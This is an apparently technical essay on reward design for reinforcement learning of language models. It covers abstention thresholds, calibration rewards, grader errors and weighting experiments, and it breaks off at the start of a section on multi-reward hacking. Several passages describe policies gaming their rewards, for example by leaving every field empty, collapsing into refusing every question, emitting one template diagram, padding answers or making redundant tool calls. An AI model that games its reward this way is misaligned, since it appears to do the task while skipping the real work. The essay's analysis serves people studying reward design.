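A penalty that sets a sensible threshold for one field can still favour an empty record over a mostly correct one. If the policy can produce only output 3, with its invented order number, or output 4, with null in every field, the empty record earns more once wh exceeds 2·wa. A penalty of 3·wa, which sets a threshold of 75%, exceeds this limit. At that penalty, with the other weights at 1, the empty record earns 2.25 and the record with three right values earns 2.

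Output 1, which leaves only the order number empty, would score higher still. The problem arises when the policy rarely or never produces that record, which may happen early in training. Longer records are less vulnerable. If a record has n fields and exactly one should be null, inventing a value for that field scores lower than leaving every field empty only when wh > (n − 2)·wa. For 20 fields, the penalty would have to exceed 18 times the accuracy weight.

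In November 2025, Jain, Singhvi and colleagues reported a related failure in a half-billion-parameter model that screens job applicants (*A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*). The model returns a JSON object with a score and a verdict, either "SELECTED" or "REJECTED". The researchers fine-tuned it on artificial applications and then trained it further with GRPO. In their early experiments, aggressive penalties led to what they call "excessively negative model behaviors". Like an empty field, a rejection can be the output that avoids the largest penalty. The paper does not report how large these penalties were before they were discarded.

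Jain and colleagues then adjusted the weights and score ranges by trial and error. The final reward gives the verdict a weight of 0.4, and its score depends on the kind of mistake:

| | Qualified applicant | Unqualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Model selects | +2 | −1 |
| Model rejects | −2 | 0 |

Three other terms, for numerical score, skills match and experience assessment, each have a weight of 0.2 and range from −1 to 1. The researchers also made the training milder, in what they call a "gentle polishing process", by using a learning rate one hundredth of that in fine-tuning, a single pass of 337 steps and a drift penalty with β = 0.1.

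If an applicant has probability p of being qualified, the expected reward on the verdict term is 2p − (1 − p) for selection and −2p for rejection. Selection has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 20%, so this term strongly discourages needless rejection. On 104 test applications, accuracy rose from 89.4% before GRPO to 91.4% after it, because the model rejected two unqualified applicants it had previously selected. The published scores imply that it rejected nine of 61 qualified applicants both before and after. The training may have been too gentle to change those decisions. The researchers changed the reward and the training settings together, so their results cannot show which change removed the negativity.

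### Paying a model to abstain

Several groups train models to answer factual questions with a three-valued reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". Answering pays when p − (1 − p) > r, or

p > (1 + r)/2

Setting r to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 gives a threshold of 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold as much as tripling the penalty for a wrong answer would.

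In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared these rewards with one that gives −1 to every response except a right answer. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, and tested it on other questions from the same set.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two values, 1 and −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
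| Three values, r = −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three values, r = 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three values, r = 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention. GRPO contributes to this, because wrong answers and abstentions get the same score, so a group that contains only these gives no signal. With r = 0, abstentions in such a group have a positive advantage. Compared with the two-valued reward, this setting halved wrong answers and reduced right answers by 3.7 points. The loss of right answers was larger on MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions require several facts. Right answers there fell from 26.1% to 15.0%, while wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%.

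Wei and colleagues recommend r = 0 because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score weights answers exactly as the reward with r = 0 does, so it favours this setting. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one, the net scores are −23.0 for r = −0.5, −1.6 for r = 0 and 3.1 for r = 0.5. The setting with the 75% threshold, r = 0.5, then scores highest, as the formula predicts. If a wrong answer counts only a third as much as a right one, the formula predicts that r = −0.5 will score highest, but it scores 48.7, below the 50.1 for r = 0.

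The researchers also tried to reward abstention only when appropriate. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was right, they gave a reward of 1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response. The truthfulness score fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training. A designer who labels invoice fields as unreadable because an early model failed on them could have the same problem.

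The same reward can affect two models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite (two billion parameters) and Qwen (four billion), on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| r | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: "I don't know" | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: "I don't know" |
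|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The test set has only about 100 questions, but the contrast is too large to be chance. A likely reason is that the models started with different accuracy. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, so answering every question would give it an average reward of −0.06, less than it would get by always abstaining at r = 0 or r = 0.3. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering every question would give it an average of 0.35, more than it would get by always abstaining at any of the four settings.

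Granite abstained on every question at r = 0.3, but it would still have earned more reward by answering some. At r = 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. If it had answered the same questions at r = 0.3, it would have earned an average of 0.43 on each, compared with 0.3 for abstaining.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite had the opposite difficulty. It hardly ever wrote "I don't know" before training, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce, and after training with r = −0.25 it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, and applied reinforcement learning at r = −0.5. The resulting model abstained on 39% of problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong without the fine-tuning. Right answers therefore fell by 31 points, while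 wrong answers fell by only 8. Random examples of abstention teach a model to abstain, but not when. For invoices, examples with null only in fields that are absent or unreadable would be safer.

Some newer methods vary the reward r instead of fixing it. For models that search for evidence, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for refusing a question at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering it correctly, and lowers that reward when refusals in a batch become too frequent. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward according to how much the sampled answers to a question agree. It had a modest advantage over a fixed three-valued reward, doing better on 17 of 31 datasets without losing accuracy. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) keeps a fixed reward but lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning, which avoids the computation needed to finish an answer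 that is likely to be wrong.

All these experiments score a single answer to a question. An invoice record contains several answers, and plain GRPO gives the whole record one advantage. If the model correctly leaves the order number empty but gets the date wrong, training may make both outputs less likely.

### How training can miss the threshold

The threshold formula assumes that the policy can weigh each question separately. Che and colleagues show how a model can instead drift towards refusing everything. In their simplified model, the policy answers with probability a, which depends on an adjustable number v:

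a = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and an abstention earns 0, the slope of the expected reward with respect to v is

a(1 − a)·(p − (1 − p)·λ)

The second factor is positive above the threshold and negative below it, so training should raise v for questions the model can answer and lower it for the others. But if the questions share parameters and most fall below the threshold, training can lower v for all of them. As a approaches 0, so does the factor a(1 − a), and training hardly raises v again, even for questions the model could answer well.

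The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not prevent this. Its slope is β·a(1 − a)·(v − v0), where v0 is the starting value of v, so it vanishes along with the slope of the reward. The average reward rises towards 0 as the model stops losing points for wrong answers, which looks like improvement on a training curve.

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse: answering every question must lose reward on average, the questions must share a bounded signal of confidence, and abstaining must be one of the model's actions. Granite at r = 0.3 fits this description, because always answering would have earned less than always abstaining, although Jha and colleagues did not set out to test the theory. Che and colleagues' proof does not cover an ordinary language model that uses the same parameters for answers and refusals, but in their experiments, language models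 took no more than ten optimisation steps to stop answering questions they could still solve. In a single run, a larger, seven-billion-parameter model later began answering again.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can also erase the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Suppose that seven of eight outputs leave the stained total empty, one fills it in, and the records are otherwise identical. As with the single missing wrapper in the previous section, the size of the penalty cancels out, and the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. Training therefore encourages any guess with a better than 50% chance of being right, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues give the example of a penalty of 4.5, which should set the threshold for guessing at 82% but sets it at 50% once answers are rare. In real records other fields usually vary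 too, and then the size of the penalty matters again.

### Rewarding a stated probability

A model can also write down how likely its answer is to be right and leave the decision to a program. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this. Let C be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the probability that the model states. The reward is

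R = C − (q − C)²

The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If the true probability is p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. If a guess has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected error of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33.

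With q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The policy therefore maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

Without the accuracy term, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), and the policy could reach the maximum of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a probability of 0. To make sure that such an answer never earns more than one with a probability p of being right, whatever the value of p, the weight for accuracy must be at least as large as the weight for the Brier score. If a designer multiplied C by 0.5, for example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06 on average, less than the 0 earned by the wrong answer.

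Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues warn against it because it has no lower bound. When it is added to C, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated probability of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 gets 0. A larger weight for accuracy narrows the range of probabilities where the deliberately wrong answer scores higher, but never eliminates it.

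To test the Brier version, Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs among distractors, and they removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples. The model therefore often had to answer without the information it needed, like an extraction model given an invoice with a missing field. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by the model's stated probability and compared that probability with the share of correct answers in each group.

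| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Improving calibration reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. Part of the calibration gain came from the model discussing its own uncertainty, which helped raise the average output from 92 to 249 tokens. When the researchers told the trained model to omit this discussion, its outputs averaged 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

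If an invoice model stated a probability for each field, a program could replace every value below wh/(wa + wh) with null. The designer could then choose wh for each customer after training. Che and colleagues recommend the same arrangement, in which the model always answers and a program decides afterwards whether to use the answer. Because the model has no option to abstain, it cannot learn to abstain on every question during training. In their experiments, this approach raised the share of questions answered and improved both accuracy and calibration.

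Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model gives wrong answers if it always has to answer. Applying a threshold afterwards meets this objection as long as the probabilities are reliable. On unfamiliar datasets, Damani and colleagues' model still had a calibration error of 0.21, so values with a stated probability of 90% might be right much less often. Invoices with an unusual layout could cause the same problem, so a designer should check the probabilities on such invoices before relying on a threshold.

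### When the detector makes mistakes

A penalty applies only to the faults that a program detects. Suppose the detector misses 20% of invented values. An invented value then costs 0.8·wh on average, and filling the field pays when

p > 0.8·wh/(wa + 0.8·wh)

With equal weights, the threshold falls from 50% to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. If the misses are random, the designer can restore the 50% threshold by raising the penalty to 1.25·wa.

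The detector may also flag correct values, such as converted dates. If it flags a fraction f of them, a correct value earns only wa − f·wh on average, and the threshold rises. The table shows the effect of both errors.

| wh/wa | No errors | 20% of inventions missed | 10% of right values flagged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% | 53% | 47% |
| 3 | 75% | 71% | 81% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 88% | 99% | 99% |

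False alarms matter more as the penalty grows. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and a penalty more than ten times the accuracy weight, even a value certain to be right loses reward on average, so the policy gets more reward by leaving the field empty.

Real detectors also make systematic errors, which an average error rate can hide. If the detector only searches the invoice text, the policy can copy the invoice number into the order number field without a penalty, and it loses only the accuracy credit for a correct null. If the search flags every converted date, a correct date earns wa − wh each time. The policy would then do better to leave the date empty if the penalty wh is larger than the accuracy weight wa.

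When one program judges both accuracy and invention, its mistakes have a larger effect, because a wrong value that it accepts escapes the penalty and also earns wa. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders occasionally accept a wrong answer as correct. If a grader does this 20% of the time and the weights are equal, the guessing threshold falls to 37.5%, compared with 44% when a separate accuracy check still marks the value as wrong.

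A poor grader can do a lot of harm, as Wei and colleagues found when they replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based check. The reward was still 1, 0 or −1, but the trained model abstained on the vast majority of questions. It gave wrong answers only 3.6% of the time, and its truthfulness score of −3.6 implies that it gave almost no right ones. The rule probably rejected many correct answers because their wording differed from the reference, so answering would have tended to score lower than abstaining even when the model knew the answer.

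## What happened when experimenters varied the weights

When a designer triples the weight of a term, the trained model may score no better on that term, or even worse. The best policy under the new weights may be poor on that term, or it may be good on it but training fails to reach it. To check whether training fell short, we can score several trained policies with the same reward. If a policy trained with one set of weights scores lower under those weights than a policy the same model reached with another set, training has missed the optimum.

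Experiments also differ in what they change. Removing a term sets its weight to 0, so the reward no longer depends on that property. Changing a weight keeps the term but alters how it trades off against the others. Changing the scale multiplies the whole reward by a single factor, and plain GRPO cancels that factor when it standardises the rewards in each group. Many published comparisons combine these changes, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a result.

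### Six rewards for process diagrams

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, compared six rewards for models that draw business processes. The model reads a description of a process, such as the handling of an order, and returns a diagram of it as JSON. A program then converts the JSON to BPMN, a standard notation for such diagrams. The output is invalid if it does not parse, if the conversion fails, or if the diagram has fewer than two elements. Invalid outputs receive a fixed value, either −1 or 0. Valid outputs receive

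R = w1·syntax + w2·readability + w3·fidelity

Each score lies between 0 and 1. Syntax averages 16 checks of the notation's rules, such as whether every split in the process has a matching join. Readability (called pragmatic quality in the study) averages 15 measures of complexity and is mostly higher for small, simple diagrams. Fidelity (semantic quality) averages seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

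Two of the six rewards weight each of the three scores at 1/3 and assign −1 to invalid outputs. They are mathematically identical, but the researchers programmed them separately to check whether the implementation mattered. Another reward uses the same weights but assigns 0 to invalid outputs. The remaining three weight one score at 3/5 and the other two at 1/5 each, and assign −1 to invalid outputs.

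The researchers trained Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a variant of GRPO that standardises rewards within each group in the same way but bases policy updates on the probability of the whole output rather than of each token. They sampled four outputs per prompt and made one pass through 1,552 examples. Each model started either in its original instruction-tuned form or as a copy fine-tuned on worked examples of diagrams. The researchers tested each trained policy with and without a grammar that constrains the output. The grammar applies only after training, so the 48 configurations correspond to 24 trained policies.

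The table shows the results for the fine-tuned copies without the grammar, on 105 new descriptions with one output each.

| Reward | Llama: syntax | Llama: readability | Llama: fidelity | Llama: valid | Qwen: syntax | Qwen: readability | Qwen: fidelity | Qwen: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
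| Equal, other program | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.584 | 101 |
| Equal, invalid at 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |
| Syntax-heavy | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Readability-heavy | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Fidelity-heavy | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

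The quality scores are averages over valid outputs only, so a policy can raise its score by failing on difficult descriptions. The fidelity-heavy Llama policy's 0.564, for example, is an average over 38 diagrams and excludes the 67 descriptions for which the model produced no valid output.

After reinforcement learning with equal weights, Llama produced almost three times as many valid diagrams as before, and they were better on all three scores. They were also more consistent, with the standard deviation of readability falling from 0.085 to 0.013. Qwen improved mainly in readability and validity.

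Extra weight on one score had less predictable effects. For Llama, putting extra weight on any of the three scores lowered that score, and syntax fell the most, from 0.926 to 0.662. For Qwen, extra weight on readability raised readability from 0.923 to 0.946 but lowered syntax from 0.888 to 0.812. Extra weight on syntax barely changed Qwen's syntax score, and extra weight on fidelity slightly lowered its fidelity score. Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weights should be the default unless there is strong evidence for others.

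### What the weights favoured

The Llama policy trained with equal weights scored higher on syntax, readability and fidelity than each of the three policies trained with unequal weights, and it produced more valid outputs. It would therefore get a higher reward under any positive weights, including the ones used to train the other policies. So the syntax-heavy reward did not favour the policy that broke the rules of the notation. Training failed to find a better policy, although the same model could reach one from the same starting point.

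The next table shows the size of the shortfall by comparing the policy trained on each set of unequal weights with the policy trained on equal weights. The first two columns of figures cover only valid outputs, and the last two also count each invalid output as −1, as the training reward did.

| Weights used for scoring | Valid only: equal-weight policy | Valid only: policy trained on these weights | All outputs: equal-weight policy | All outputs: policy trained on these weights |
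|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, syntax-heavy | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Llama, readability-heavy | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Llama, fidelity-heavy | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 | −0.40 |
| Qwen, syntax-heavy | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, readability-heavy | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, fidelity-heavy | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

These figures come from the published averages on the test descriptions, so they only approximate the reward during training. The published objective includes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Such a penalty might have made a worse policy optimal because it was closer to the starting model.

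Only Qwen's readability-heavy policy clearly beats the equal-weight policy on its own reward. In that case the weights worked as intended, and the loss of syntax was a trade-off the designer had set by choosing them. The results in the other cases are weak evidence of which outputs the weights reward.

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama copy would have scored about −0.39 under the syntax-heavy reward, because two-thirds of its outputs were invalid. Training raised this to 0.32 even though syntax got worse. Making an invalid output valid adds about 1.8 points, whereas raising its syntax score by 0.1 adds 0.06, so the model could gain a lot of reward without drawing better diagrams. In the fidelity-heavy run, the model did not even learn to produce valid outputs. Its reward only rose from about −0.43 to −0.40, so this run is a poor test of its weights.

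Rombach and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight makes the comparison within each group depend mostly on one score, and that the signal becomes noisy when the four outputs hardly differ on that score. But a score that hardly varies has little influence whatever its weight, so the other two scores would determine the advantages much as they do with equal weights.

The researchers also suggest that all three scores depend on the structure of the same diagram, so pushing one score up disrupts the others. This may be true of some models, but under the syntax-heavy reward all three of Qwen's scores stayed within 0.02 of their values under equal weights. Finally, they compare the failure with a known weakness of weighted sums, which they say can produce solutions that are worse on every objective. But with positive weights, a policy that maximises a weighted sum can't be worse on every objective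 than another available policy, because the other policy would have a higher sum. Weighted sums can miss good compromises on the Pareto front, but this doesn't explain a policy so far below the front.

Their explanation of another failure fits better. The Llama model without fine-tuning also ended with poor syntax when they trained it with equal weights. They propose that its sampled diagrams were all similarly poor, so comparing them gave training no useful direction. Its scores (0.664, 0.885 and 0.546) are almost identical to those of the syntax-heavy policy (0.662, 0.884 and 0.551). Different weights and starting models appear to have led to the same kind of diagram. This suggests that Llama easily gets stuck producing such diagrams, and not only when syntax is weighted heavily.

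### One run for each reward

The two identical rewards happen to show how much results vary between runs. On the Llama model without fine-tuning, one produced a syntax score of 0.839 with 39 valid outputs, and the other produced 0.664 with 88. This gap of 0.175 is two-thirds as large as the drop of 0.264 between equal and syntax-heavy weights on the fine-tuned copy. The 0.175 gap may come from a difference between the two programs or from ordinary randomness in training.

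Statistical tests on the finished policies can show that two policies differ, but not that their rewards caused the difference. Rombach and colleagues compared pairs of policies description by description, then randomly flipped the signs of the differences to see how often chance would produce such a large average difference. For two policies trained from the fine-tuned Llama copy, with syntax scores of 0.869 and 0.926, the p-value was below 0.00002 even though their rewards were identical.

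The case for equal weights also becomes weaker when we include the models without fine-tuning:

| Reward | Llama: syntax | Llama: readability | Llama: fidelity | Llama: valid | Qwen: syntax | Qwen: readability | Qwen: fidelity | Qwen: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 | 94 |
| Equal, other program | 0.839 | 0.937 | 0.577 | 39 | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.609 | 87 |
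| Equal, invalid at 0 | 0.850 | 0.923 | 0.583 | 76 | 0.784 | 0.935 | 0.598 | 97 |
| Syntax-heavy | 0.769 | 0.843 | 0.540 | 26 | 0.898 | 0.920 | 0.586 | 90 |
| Readability-heavy | 0.836 | 0.929 | 0.517 | 83 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.584 | 88 |
| Fidelity-heavy | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.588 | 93 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.594 | 96 |

On this version of Llama, the fidelity-heavy reward beat the main equal-weight reward on all three scores and on validity. On this version of Qwen, it produced the study's highest syntax score, 0.928, although syntax had a weight of only 1/5.

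Across both models and both starting points, a reward emphasised one score in 12 cases. The emphasised score was higher than under the main equal-weight reward in six cases, and higher than under a second, identical equal-weight reward in five. We would expect about the same result if emphasis had no consistent effect. The clearest exception is Qwen's readability score, which was higher with extra weight in all four comparisons.

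The syntax-heavy weights may still have harmed Llama. To show this, the researchers would have to train the model several times with each reward, then compare the average results or the number of runs that end in the poor state.

### The penalty for invalid diagrams

Raising the reward for an invalid output from −1 to 0 effectively reduces the weight on validity but does not remove it. A valid diagram from the fine-tuned Llama copy averages about 0.73 under equal weights, so the gap between valid and invalid outputs falls from about 1.73 to 0.73.

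The penalty had no measurable effect on the fine-tuned Llama copy. Training raised the copy's valid outputs from 36 of 105 to 99 without the penalty and to 102 with it. Rombach and colleagues say this is because fine-tuning had already made invalid outputs rare, but the copy started with far fewer valid outputs than Qwen, which had 78. A simpler explanation is that a gap of 0.73 was enough, especially as standardising the rewards within each group makes the size of the gap matter less.

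Qwen changed much more. Without the penalty, it converged on one simple template for nearly every description. Its syntax score was 0.750 with a standard deviation of only 0.002, so nearly every diagram satisfied about 12 of the 16 rules. Readability rose to 0.964 because the diagrams were so small. Fidelity, which is based on similarity to the reference, fell only from 0.567 to 0.547, even though the structure no longer depended on the description.

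Rombach and colleagues argue that the penalty prevents this by preserving variety, because different processes need different structures and a policy that must stay valid for all of them can't rely on a single template. But the template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, more than any other Qwen policy achieved, so staying valid evidently did not require variety.

The recomputed rewards also count against this explanation. The table compares the template with the policy Qwen learned with the penalty, using equal weights throughout.

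| How the reward treats invalid outputs | Template policy | Policy trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.754 | 0.793 |
| Counts them as 0 | 0.747 | 0.762 |
| Counts them as −1 | 0.737 | 0.724 |

Training produced the template under a reward that scored invalid outputs at 0. The template earns slightly less under that reward than the more varied policy, so training again missed a better policy that the model could reach. If invalid outputs score −1 instead, the template earns slightly more, because it has one invalid output and the other policy has four. The margins are small, but the penalty appears to make the template more attractive as a final policy.

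The penalty may nevertheless have affected training. Qwen's two runs without it ended with syntax scores of 0.750 and 0.784, while the four equal-weight runs with it ended between 0.875 and 0.895. This is better evidence than a single pair of runs. When a group contains an invalid output, a large penalty may shrink the advantage of the simplest diagrams over the other valid ones, as a large validity weight does. That might slow the drift towards a template.

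### Removing a term

If a reward omits a property, the model can lose that property during training without penalty. In a small experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters trained for 100 steps on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, with one run per reward. The format term checked for answer tags. Accuracy in the table is the share of outputs whose last number was the right answer.

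| Reward | Format before | Format after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 | 1.000 | 0.228 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy, 0.3 format | 0.390 | 0.838 | 0.258 | 0.325 |

The starting values differ slightly because the format-only run used different hardware.

With format as the only reward term, accuracy had fallen to 0.060 by step 20. Any answer in tags earned 1, whether it was correct or wrong, so the reward neither favoured nor discouraged this loss. A policy that solved every problem and one that solved none could be equally optimal if both had perfect format, and nothing in the reward determined which of them training would reach.

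The combined reward removed that freedom, and accuracy ended only 0.01 below its value in the accuracy-only run. That difference is far too small to interpret with 50 test problems and one run per reward. The two single-term runs are more informative because their losses are so large. They agree with Hu and Wu's experiment on recipes, in which removing the structure term roughly halved structural accuracy.

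Agents that call tools can show a similar effect. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trains models that use search and image tools. It rewards calls that serve the goal and calls that obtain new information, and it penalises repeating the same goal. Every version also kept a format term. When the only other term was the reward for serving the goal, the model averaged 5.36 calls per question and its average score on search tasks fell to 34.6. With all the terms, it scored 59.4 and made about 71% fewer calls. A policy can earn credit for suitable goals by making many calls, and the two missing terms had distinguished useful calls from redundant ones. The comparison doesn't show which of the two was more important, because the researchers removed both at once.

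A designer can also keep a term and its weight but change how the term is calculated. *ToolRL* (2025) compares two correctness scores. One gives separate credit for a tool's name, its parameter names and their values, while the other, coarser score gives credit only if the whole call is right. Reward rose less during training with the coarser score, partly because it gives less reward to the same imperfect call. The reward curves therefore exaggerate the difference in what the models learned.

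### Adding terms to a reward that works

In *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, Pradipta trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 GSM8K problems, comparing three rewards. Pradipta repeated the training with five random seeds for each reward, which few comparisons of this kind do. All three rewards gave zero to any output in the wrong format.

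| | Two terms | Four terms | Five terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Weight for format | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight for length | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight for avoiding repetition | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight for step markers | – | – | 0.1 |
| Accuracy after training | 48.4% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
| Average length in tokens | 287 | 412 | 385 |

The thesis concludes that simple rewards work better than complex ones. With four terms, training collapsed in three of the five runs, as the model learned to write long answers with little content. The term that rewarded step markers, such as "Step 1", also appears to have been unnecessary. Under the two-term reward, 64.9% of outputs already contained them. Rewarding them raised the figure to nearly 100% without making the answers more accurate.

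The length term explains the long answers, but it doesn't make them optimal. Its value rises with length, from 0.8 to 1.8 for a correct answer and from −0.9 to −0.1 for a wrong one. The term has a weight of 0.1, so lengthening a wrong answer adds at most 0.08 to the total reward. Under the four-term reward, a correct answer earns at least 0.93 in total and a wrong answer at most 0.09.

We can use these limits to compare the policies without their exact scores. If every output had the right format, as nearly all did, the policy trained on two terms would earn at least 0.43 under the four-term reward. The policy trained on four terms earned at most 0.32. The extra terms therefore made training harder without changing which policy was better. The same calculation is inconclusive for the five-term reward because the possible ranges overlap.

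At an accuracy of 22.8%, about a fifth of groups of six outputs would contain no correct answer. In those groups, standardisation would turn small differences in length into full-sized advantages, which may be how the long answers became dominant. The thesis instead attributes the instability to conflicts between the terms, but does not measure those conflicts.

Five seeds make the drop in accuracy much more credible than a single run would. The experiment still can't show that the number of terms caused it, because adding the new terms also cut the weight for format from 0.2 to 0.05. Adding only the length term, with the other weights kept in their original proportions, would be more informative. The five-term reward did better than the four-term one, so more terms did not always mean worse results.

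### Changing one weight at a time

Experiments that keep the same terms and vary one weight are easier to interpret. *AdaVDR* (2026), which trains models to use tools to answer questions about videos, gives necessary tool calls a weight of 1 and varies the weight for calls the model could have skipped. The table shows the results on two test sets.

| Weight for skippable calls | VideoDR: accuracy | VideoDR: calls | VDR-EE: accuracy | VDR-EE: calls |
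|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61.0% | 9.10 | 50.8% | 10.50 |
| 0.3 | 63.0% | 9.55 | 52.4% | 11.05 |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 10.10 | 54.0% | 11.65 |
| 0.5 | 66.0% | 10.67 | 55.2% | 12.26 |
| 0.6 | 62.0% | 11.75 | 52.0% | 13.40 |

The number of calls rose steadily with the weight on both test sets, as expected if the policy responds to its reward. Accuracy rose until the weight reached 0.5, then fell. *AdaVDR* suggests that small weights give too little credit to skippable calls that return correct evidence, and that large ones encourage redundant calls. The agreement between the two test sets is somewhat reassuring, but both test the same trained models, so a run that happened to go badly at 0.6 would lower accuracy on both.

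In *AdaReasoner* (2026), a larger weight on tool use helped across most of the range. The researchers trained a model for 100 steps on a visual task with navigation and verification parts, and tested it on two versions of the task.

| Weight for tool use : weight for accuracy | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 71.5% | 57.4% |
| 1 : 2 | 70.6% | 63.1% |
| 1 : 1 | 78.7% | 70.5% |
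| 2 : 1 | 93.3% | 82.3% |

The first row removes the tool term, while the others only change its weight. On the first version of the task, adding the term at half the weight of accuracy made no appreciable difference. Raising it to twice the weight of accuracy improved the overall score by more than 20 points, mainly because navigation rose from 49.5% to 90.3%. The best weights therefore favoured tool use over accuracy, the term that measured success. This can happen when a term rewards a skill that the task requires, and good navigation presumably depended on using the tools well. In Rombach and colleagues' study, by contrast, a simpler diagram could score well on readability without representing the process any better. The best ratio in *AdaReasoner* was also the highest one tested, so a larger weight might have raised the score further or started to lower it.

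Such comparisons are small partly because they require a lot of compute. *MENTOR* (2025), which trains small models to use tools with guidance from a larger one, notes that an exhaustive search would need a complete training run for every set of weights. Liu and colleagues made five runs per method on tool calls, but they varied the normalisation and kept the weights fixed.

### When a small weight still takes over

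Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested how small the weight of a secondary term must be before it stops doing damage. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and, in one experiment, a reward for negative answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so the two terms nearly always conflict. If w is the weight for negative answers, the reward is

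R = (1 − w)·correct + w·negative

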